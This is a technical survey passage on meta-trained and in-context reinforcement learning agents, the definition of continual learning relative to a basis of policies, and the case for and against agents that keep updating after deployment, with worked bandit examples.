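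This is good evidence that meta-training can find Bayes-optimal policies for small problems. Backward induction can quickly solve such problems with two levers and 20 pulls, so a network isn't needed. Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may fail to find it. For those tasks, there is usually no known optimum to compare the network's policy with.

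The training objective also determines how the agent handles uncertainty. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that ordinary meta-training produces agents that maximize only expected reward and act in new situations as if the probabilities were known. It proposes changes to the training procedure that make agents sensitive to risk or to their own lack of knowledge.

### Learning from recorded histories or from the right answers

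Training on reward is slow, and later methods train on prediction instead. Laskin and colleagues introduced one such method, *algorithm distillation*, in 2022. A transformer learns to predict the actions of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from records of its whole learning process, during which performance improves over many episodes. If the transformer predicts these actions well, it also improves on a new task without any change to its weights.

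*Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how such training works in practice. The researchers save copies of the original algorithm's policy at different stages, run each copy, and train the transformer to match its action probabilities. They also add an estimate of the current copy's performance to the context. On a new task, the transformer has to predict this estimate itself.

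An ideal imitator explores as its teacher did. If the teacher used posterior sampling, the imitator has the same regret as posterior sampling, even when the Bayes-optimal policy would have lower regret.

The *decision-pretrained transformer*, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from examples that pair a record of actions and rewards from some task with the best action for that task, which the trainer knows. Training minimises the average of −log π(a⋆ | h), where a⋆ is the best action and h the record. The average is lowest when π(a | h) equals the probability, given h, that a is the best action. Posterior sampling chooses actions with these same probabilities when it makes a new draw before every action.

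The two objectives lead to different policies even in the two-lever example. Over ten pulls, an ideal decision-pretrained transformer gets an average total reward of about 7.5, as posterior sampling does, while a network trained successfully on reward gets 7.7.

The difference can be much larger when the agent must act purely to gain information. Suppose that, before choosing between the two locking doors, the agent can spend a step reading a sign that shows which room is good. Someone who already knows which room is good would never read the sign, so reading it is never the correct action in the training data. The ideal decision-pretrained transformer therefore goes through a door at random and loses about half the available reward. A network successfully trained to maximize reward reads the sign and loses one step.

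### Low regret without Bayesian beliefs

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether decision-pretrained transformers behave as the theory describes. In each of three settings, they looked for two properties that every posterior sampler must have. The settings were levers with normally distributed payoffs, levers that succeed or fail, and levers whose payoffs depend on shared features.

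The order of the evidence shouldn't matter, so after a success and a failure on the same lever, the probability of pulling it again should be the same whichever came first. Chen and colleagues took the records from 5,000 tasks, sorted the payoffs by size, and checked whether the transformer's probabilities changed on average. They also replaced each lever's payoffs with different ones that had the same average.

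The other property is that an agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Suppose a posterior sampler thinks the noisy lever is equally likely to be good or bad. Its probability that the lever is good will rise to 0.8 after a success and fall to 0.2 after a failure. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the transformer a part that predicts rewards. They let it generate thousands of continuations of the same record and checked whether its probabilities, averaged over the continuations, stayed where they started.

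The original transformer failed every test of the first property, and the versions that predict rewards failed nearly every test of both. Removing the transformer's information about the order of events fixed the problem with sorting, but not the other failures. Even so, one version had almost the same regret as posterior sampling on the levers with normally distributed payoffs, so low regret is poor evidence that a network forms Bayesian beliefs.

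Failing these tests doesn't show that a network acts badly, either. With 5,000 samples, a test can detect differences too small to affect the reward much. A Bayes-optimal policy can also fail the second test. With the two levers, it pulls the uncertain one first with probability 1, then keeps pulling it with probability one half on average. An agent that explores deliberately can plan to change its probabilities in this way, unlike a posterior sampler.

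Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues, which found similar departures from Bayesian prediction in language models including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

### Language models and misleading names

A language model's training text gives it expectations about every new task. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) measures how these affect exploration by giving the options names that hint, helpfully or misleadingly, at which is best. In one set of tests, the payoffs had no random variation, so a single try showed an option's value.

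With helpful names, Qwen3-8B had a normalised regret of 0.01 after nine turns. With misleading names, its regret was 0.95, close to the worst result of 1.00. The larger Qwen3-14B had a regret of 0.49 with misleading names, but the still larger Qwen3-32B had 0.79. With neutral names made of letters and digits, Qwen3-14B explored more than Qwen3-8B and had lower regret, 0.17 compared with 0.40. All three models are small by the standards of late 2026, so these results don't show how the strongest models explore.

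Names usually carry information, so relying on one isn't necessarily a mistake. But with so little noise, a test wastes at most one turn. With nine pulls of the two original levers, an agent should test the uncertain one whenever its chance of being good is above 14%. Never trying a differently named option would make sense only if the model gave the names very heavy weight.

### Where trained policies fall short

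The training objective puts no weight on tasks outside the training distribution, so a network can do anything on those tasks without lowering its expected reward in training. Wang and colleagues found that their networks still worked to some extent on related tasks, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

Rare tasks inside the distribution can cause the same problem. If one task in a million contains a trap, a network trained on 20,000 tasks has about a 2% chance of encountering one. An exact planner with the same prior would take the trap into account, and would avoid it if that meant giving up little enough reward. The trained network may never have received a training signal to avoid it. To train the network to avoid such traps, the designer has to include these tasks more often than they occur in the distribution or train for much longer.

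Training can also fail to reward exploration. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that RL² learns to explore because its objective adds up reward over several episodes of the same task, so information from one episode can raise the reward in the next. If the designer cleared the memory after every episode, training would not reward the network for gathering information that is useful only in later episodes.

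The length of the training tasks matters for the same reason. Suppose the uncertain lever has a 5% chance of being good. Trying it raises the expected total only if the task lasts at least 29 pulls, so a network trained perfectly on 20-pull tasks never tries it. If the designer runs this network for a million pulls and the lever is good, the network loses about 400,000, although it is Bayes-optimal for the tasks it was trained on.

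Even with long enough tasks, the network may not learn to explore. Suppose the odds are equal, there are ten pulls, and a half-trained network always returns to the steady lever after trying the uncertain one. Trying it once then gives an expected reward of 0.5 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.9, compared with 6 for never trying it. Training on reward therefore discourages trying the uncertain lever, although a network that also used the result would get 7.7. Trying it raises the expected reward only if the network then stays with a successful lever at least about 6% of the time.

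Another limit is the amount of history a network can use. A transformer's context has a maximum length, while an unbroken stream can go on indefinitely. The earlier agent abandons the noisy lever when failures outnumber successes by two, so it has a 6.3% chance of ever abandoning a good one. If it could see only the last two payoffs and gave up after two failures, it would abandon a good lever after 30 pulls on average. With a longer window, it would usually take many more pulls. But if any sequence of payoffs that fits in the window makes the agent give up, and a good lever can produce that sequence, the agent will eventually abandon a good lever.

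A network can avoid this by storing a summary, such as the difference between successes and failures, in place of the raw payoffs. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, ask how small such a summary can be. They study temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate how much future reward each state is worth. Each round adjusts a list of estimates v according to

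v ← v + α(b − Av)

where α is the size of the adjustment, and b and A summarise the observed transitions and rewards. Starting from zero, the estimates after L rounds are a combination of b, Ab, A²b and so on, up to L terms. If some of these terms are combinations of the others, the network needs fewer numbers to reproduce the estimates.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if the network has to reproduce every round exactly with one shared linear readout, the minimum size of the summary is the number of independent terms. An approximate summary can be much smaller. In one experiment, a summary accurate to 0.01 was 88.7% smaller than the standard statistics for this method. But these results concern estimating the value of a given policy, and an agent that explores also has to remember what it has not yet tried.

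*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies environments that change over time, where old evidence can become misleading. In this setting, too, a transformer with fixed weights adapts only through the history it receives as input. If that history becomes too long for the planned memory, or the tasks fall outside the range the designer planned for, the transformer has no other way to adapt. This is one argument for letting deployed agents keep updating their weights.

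## When does a limited agent do better by never settling on one policy?

Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and before each new pull they swap roles with probability 0.001. An agent that always pulls the same lever gets an average reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that stays with a lever after a 1 and switches after a 0 averages 0.999, because it pulls the wrong lever only just after a swap. It never settles on a lever, but it follows one rule forever. Whether it ever stops learning therefore depends on whether the policies it could settle on include rules like this one or only fixed choices of lever.

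### A definition of learning that never stops

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, make this choice explicit. They treat an agent as a history-dependent policy λ and start from a *basis*, a set B of policies that the agent might follow. As in deviation regret, a learning rule σ selects one member of B after each history. The basis *generates* the agent if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour:

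λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that λ can meet in the environment

Here σ(h) is the selected policy, and σ(h)(h) is the set of action probabilities that this policy gives at h.

The agent *reaches* the basis B if, after at least one possible history, it acts exactly like a single member of B forever. If B generates the agent and no such history exists, the agent is a *continual learner* relative to B. A problem belongs to *continual reinforcement learning* if all the best agents the designer could choose are continual learners.

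For the swapping levers, let the basis B consist of "always left" and "always right". The agent that switches levers after a 0 never reaches B, because the levers can always swap again. In the original problem, where one lever is steady and the other uncertain, an agent that tries the uncertain lever once and then keeps the better one reaches the corresponding basis after that pull.

Abel and colleagues prove that every agent can be described as searching some basis that doesn't contain it. If the histories the agent can meet are numbered, one base policy can copy the agent on even-numbered histories and do something different on odd-numbered ones, while another does the reverse. Neither policy is the agent, but a rule that switches between them according to the history's number reproduces it exactly. The same construction works with any larger number of policies, so there are infinitely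 many such bases.

The theorem concerns descriptions of behaviour, so it doesn't show that anything inside the agent is searching. If the two base policies alternate at successive steps, even an agent that always pulls the left lever is a continual learner relative to them.

Changing the basis can also reclassify a learner as a fixed policy. If "stay after a 1, change after a 0" is added to the basis for the swapping levers, the agent that follows this rule has settled before its first pull, although its actions are the same as before. Abel and colleagues prove that a designer can nearly always do this to a whole problem by adding the best agents to the basis. The only exception is when the basis and the best agents together include every agent the designer could choose.

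This seems to make the definition empty. Abel and colleagues reply that any definition of learning or convergence probably has to rest on some arbitrary reference object. They also point out that practical limits narrow the choice of basis. For example, memory and computing power limit the size of the neural network a designer can use. Each setting of that network's weights is a member of the basis, and gradient descent is the learning rule that moves between them.

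The second reply is stronger, but it means that "never stops learning" describes an agent together with its hardware. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) accordingly defines a target setting in which the agent must learn online under declared limits on storage, model capacity and computation, with no resets and no signal when one task ends and another begins.

The same six researchers also proposed two tests of convergence based on a limited agent's internal states, in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023). Under the first, the agent has converged when the smallest number of states needed to describe its future behaviour can no longer fall. Under the second, it has converged when its performance changes only if its internal state changes. The agent with the swapping levers passes the first test from the start, because it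 will always need exactly two states, one for each lever it might pull next.

### Ten hidden tasks

Abel and colleagues illustrate their definition with ten Markov decision processes that share the same states and actions but differ in their transitions and rewards. At each step, the environment switches to another process with probability 0.001, so a process lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent sees its state but not which process is active. Each process has its own optimal policy, so none of these policies stays best.

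They compared two versions of *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from each action a in each state s. After each step, it moves the relevant estimate towards a new target, made up of the reward it has just received and the estimated value of the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [target − Q(s, a)]

One version of the agent kept the step size α at 0.1, while the other shrank it to zero over time. Both took a random action 15% of the time. With α = 0.1, the last 22 updates carry more than 90% of the weight in an estimate, so the agent soon adapts to a new process. If α shrinks like 1/n, the ten-thousandth update moves the estimate by only a ten-thousandth of the difference between it and the new target.

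The version with the constant step size earned more reward on average over 250 runs. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising. The experiment shows that an agent in a changing world loses reward if it stops responding to evidence, but it doesn't show that the agent has to keep relearning. A policy with room to store good behaviour for all ten processes could use recent rewards to work out which one was active, and could keep switching behaviour forever without changing what it had stored.

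### When storage runs out

In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) propose that a continual learner should maximise long-run average reward subject to a limit on computation per step. By this standard, forgetting does no harm if the information will never be useful again, and little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. They compare such relearning to a person relearning how to fill in the same tax form every year.

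The main example is a forecaster of electricity prices in a world with two seasons, where each season's pattern never changes. A large network can store both patterns, take the season as an input, and stop learning. A network with room for only one pattern has to relearn the pattern each time the season changes. If a season lasts 180 days and relearning takes ten days of poor forecasts, the small network forecasts badly about 6% of the time. If it stopped learning after one season, it would forecast badly half the time.

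In general, a limited agent can respond differently to more situations if its weights keep changing. Suppose a network has k bits of weights and m bits of working memory. With its weights frozen, it can be in at most 2ᵐ internal states. If its weights can change too, it can be in up to 2ᵏ⁺ᵐ. So when no single setting of the weights gives good behaviour after every history, changing the weights can do better than any frozen setting. An agent with unlimited memory and computing power gains nothing from changing its weights, because it can keep its whole history and follow the Bayes-optimal policy.

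Limited storage also means regret may never vanish, even in an unchanging environment. In another of Kumar and colleagues' examples, an agent predicts a sequence of bits. Each bit differs from the one before with a fixed but unknown probability p, and each correct prediction earns a reward of 1. Without a memory limit, the agent can estimate p and eventually predict as well as if it knew p. If every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, its long-run accuracy averages 75%.

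Suppose the agent can carry only one bit from one step to the next. Kumar and colleagues state that its best policy is to store the latest observation and use the prior average of p to decide whether to predict a change. If all values of p are equally likely, this policy predicts correctly 50% of the time.

One bit can in fact do slightly better. Let the agent store its next prediction, predict 0 after seeing a 1, and predict the opposite of its last prediction after seeing a 0. For a given p, it is right with long-run frequency

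(1 + p) / (4 − 2p)

which averages about 54%. But no one-bit agent can reach 75%. For small p it would always have to predict a repeat of the latest bit, and for large p always a change, and a single rule for updating one bit can't do both. The claim that regret persists therefore survives, although the stated optimum is wrong for this prior.

Average reward usually doesn't depend on how quickly an agent learns, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it does when there is always something new to learn. In one example, an agent chooses which of two coins to toss and earns 1 for heads. At every step, each coin has a fixed chance of being swapped for a new one with a different bias. A slow learner loses reward after every replacement, so its long-run average is lower.

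The agent also has to decide how quickly to discard old evidence. Kumar and colleagues analyse an agent that tracks a drifting quantity from noisy measurements by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new one. With a larger fraction, the agent takes in new information faster but also loses old information faster. The best fraction is smaller when the quantity drifts more slowly. They prove that the best fraction doesn't depend on how much information the agent can store, although less storage makes the estimate worse.

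### Regret against a limited target

If an agent can't store what an ideal planner would know, its regret against that planner can keep growing and may be a poor measure of how well the agent was designed. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the analyst choose a *learning target*, some unknown quantity that the agent might learn about, and a *target policy* that acts with knowledge of it. Regret is the target policy's average reward minus the agent's. A target is useful if the agent could learn about it in reasonable time and act on it with few resources, and if the target policy performs well enough to be worth matching.

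The result depends heavily on the choice of target. In the bit-prediction problem, the natural target is p. If the target contained every future bit, even an unlimited agent would have lasting regret. With an empty target, there would be no regret, and we would learn nothing from the comparison.

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2022) proves a bound against a target of limited complexity. The agent compresses its history into one of S *situational states*, using an update rule that the designer fixes in advance. It runs a form of Q-learning on these states, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Its planning horizon after t steps grows like t^(1/5), which, ignoring constants, is about 16 steps after a million and 63 after a billion. The bound depends on two quantities, neither of which measures the environment's complexity.

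A policy's *averaging time* τ measures how long it takes to judge the policy. Over any T steps from any history, the policy's expected average reward must lie within τ/T of its long-run average. *Distortion* Δ measures what the compression loses. The best achievable discounted total reward after an action, without the factor 1 − γ, can vary across the histories that lead to the same situational state. Δ is the largest such variation over all situational states, actions and sufficiently long planning horizons.

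If the best policy based on situational states has a finite averaging time, the agent's long-run loss is at most 4Δ per step, even against the best policy that uses the whole history. In some environments, every policy based on situational states loses at least Δ. With no distortion, regret after T steps is of order

(√(SA) + τ) · T^(4/5) + SA · T^(1/5) + τ⁵

ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten situational states, five actions and τ = 10, this falls below the largest possible loss after about 1.9 million steps. Getting the average loss down to 10% takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ steps. With the locking doors, a policy that would do well from the start can still earn nothing after a history that has already led through the wrong door. Its averaging time is then infinite and the bound is empty.

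Dong and colleagues simulated a service station where the only situational state is whether a customer is present. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free and finishes in each step with probability one half. New customers arrive less often if any of the last twelve had a long wait. Always serving fast earns the most, $0.50 per step. But serving fast only occasionally hardly helps, because one slow job among twelve is enough to reduce arrivals. An agent that tests a small increase in fast service therefore sees no benefit and stays slow. Over 200 simulations, the Q-learning agent eventually learned that its choices affected how many customers came, and its reward improved.

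The swapping levers show what this kind of comparison can miss. With a single situational state, the best policy is to pull one lever forever, which earns 0.5 per step. The distortion is 0.998, so the bound of 4Δ guarantees nothing. The agent that keeps switching earns 0.499 more per step than that policy, so its regret is negative. If the situational state instead records which lever the last payoff favours, "pull the favoured lever" is a stationary policy that earns 0.999, and there is no distortion after the first pull. With this extra bit of state, the agent can use one fixed policy instead of adapting forever, as it could when a policy was added to the basis.

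### Learning after deployment

Behdin and colleagues apply the definition to products in use. They criticise the common practice of training a policy, freezing it, and retraining it once its performance has dropped. They argue that an agent should keep learning in *measurable deployment*, where it can't find or represent an optimal policy with its resources but still receives a reliable reward signal. They exclude cases like the program that solved checkers, where a fixed policy already plays perfectly.

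A deployed agent's situation keeps changing for several reasons. Its own actions may alter the world, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. Equipment ages, markets move, and designers revise their goals. The agent also meets situations that its training never covered.

Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it on whether users accept its suggestions and release a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues report that it showed 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). These figures show the value of learning from feedback, but not how much of that value comes from continuing to learn. A model trained once on the same feedback and then frozen might have kept much of the gain, at least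 for a while.

In 2021, Lyft began to update its rules for matching drivers and passengers while the system was running. The new system brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year, provided millions of extra rides, and shortened waits. Before releasing it worldwide, Lyft tested it by alternating between matching policies in live use. This test supports the claim that the new system outperformed the old one, but the two may have differed in more ways than whether they kept learning. Lyft's team admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

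Behdin and colleagues isolate the effect of stopping learning in a simulation called Rusting Pendulum. An agent applies torque to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there while friction at the hinge gradually increases. They ran a learning agent for 250,000 steps without resets, and every 30,000 steps they copied its policy and ran the copy without further updates. The frozen copies matched the learner under constant friction once it had found a good policy, but did worse and worse under growing friction because they hadn't learned the stronger torques needed to move a rusty hinge. The pattern held across 30 runs.

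The frozen copies received only the rod's position and speed, so they couldn't distinguish a rusty hinge from a smooth one. A policy that also remembered its previous observation and torque could calculate the friction from the change in speed whenever the rod was moving. If its training had covered enough levels of friction, it could then choose the right torque without changing any weights. The experiment shows that freezing a policy with no memory is harmful here, but it doesn't compare the learner with a frozen policy that uses its history to adapt.

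Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that companies already adapt their systems by retraining them. They accept that retraining is a learning rule, but would prefer the agent to decide when it happens, because people usually make that decision and the timing then depends on what those people notice. The practical difference can be small, as with Cursor Tab, whose weights are fixed between releases but which has a new release 12 to 16 times a day.

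Behdin and colleagues value broad training as a starting point, but they expect the world to change in ways the training didn't cover, so they reject others' argument that it makes later learning unnecessary. They accept that a model with frozen weights can learn from its context, which then acts as part of its changing state. They leave open whether a limited context is enough for exploration and for tracing a late reward back to the action that caused it. They agree that their argument doesn't apply when the reward signal is missing or misleading.

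The hardest objection is about safety, since engineers can test a frozen policy before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy may become unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy. Their reply shows that freezing a policy is risky, but not that continued learning is less risky. A bad reward signal can damage an agent that updates itself but has no effect on a frozen one. But tests of a frozen model with a long context cover only a tiny fraction of the histories it might encounter, so fixed weights don't guarantee predictable behaviour.

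### One policy, but which one can be built?

An agent together with its learning rule is still one history-dependent policy, as is any learning algorithm. Advocates of continual learning accept this. Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and a policy, Kumar and colleagues describe a network and its training procedure as together producing a single policy, and Dong and colleagues describe designing an agent as specifying one policy.

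"The best agents never stop learning" and "the best agent is a fixed policy" can therefore both be true of the same agent. The first is about its behaviour relative to a limited basis, and the second is about its complete map from histories to actions. There is nothing left to argue about for a planner with unlimited resources, because it can follow the Bayes-optimal policy.

Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, require a continual learner to assess risk from a finite memory and to let new observations keep influencing that assessment forever. They argue that a standard family of time-consistent risk measures can't meet both requirements, because consistency would stop later observations from changing which of two outcomes the agent considers riskier. But consistency only requires the agent to prefer an outcome now if it would prefer that outcome after every possible observation,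 so a particular observation can still change the ranking. For example, expected reward with Bayesian updating is consistent, yet at equal odds it ranks the steady lever's next payoff above the uncertain lever's before the first pull and below it after a success.

For agents with limited resources, the disagreement is about engineering, specifically how to spend a fixed budget. A designer can spend it on a larger frozen network, a longer memory, or the computation needed to keep changing the weights. A frozen network can learn well on tasks like those it was trained on, but may learn poorly on others. Gradient descent still responds to feedback on an unfamiliar task, though it may do so slowly or overwrite something useful.

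A fair test would give both agents the same storage, computation and feedback, and expose them to changes that their training had not covered. One agent would store what it learns in its weights, while the other would keep its weights frozen and store what it learns in a working memory. Neither the ten-task experiment nor the pendulum makes this comparison.
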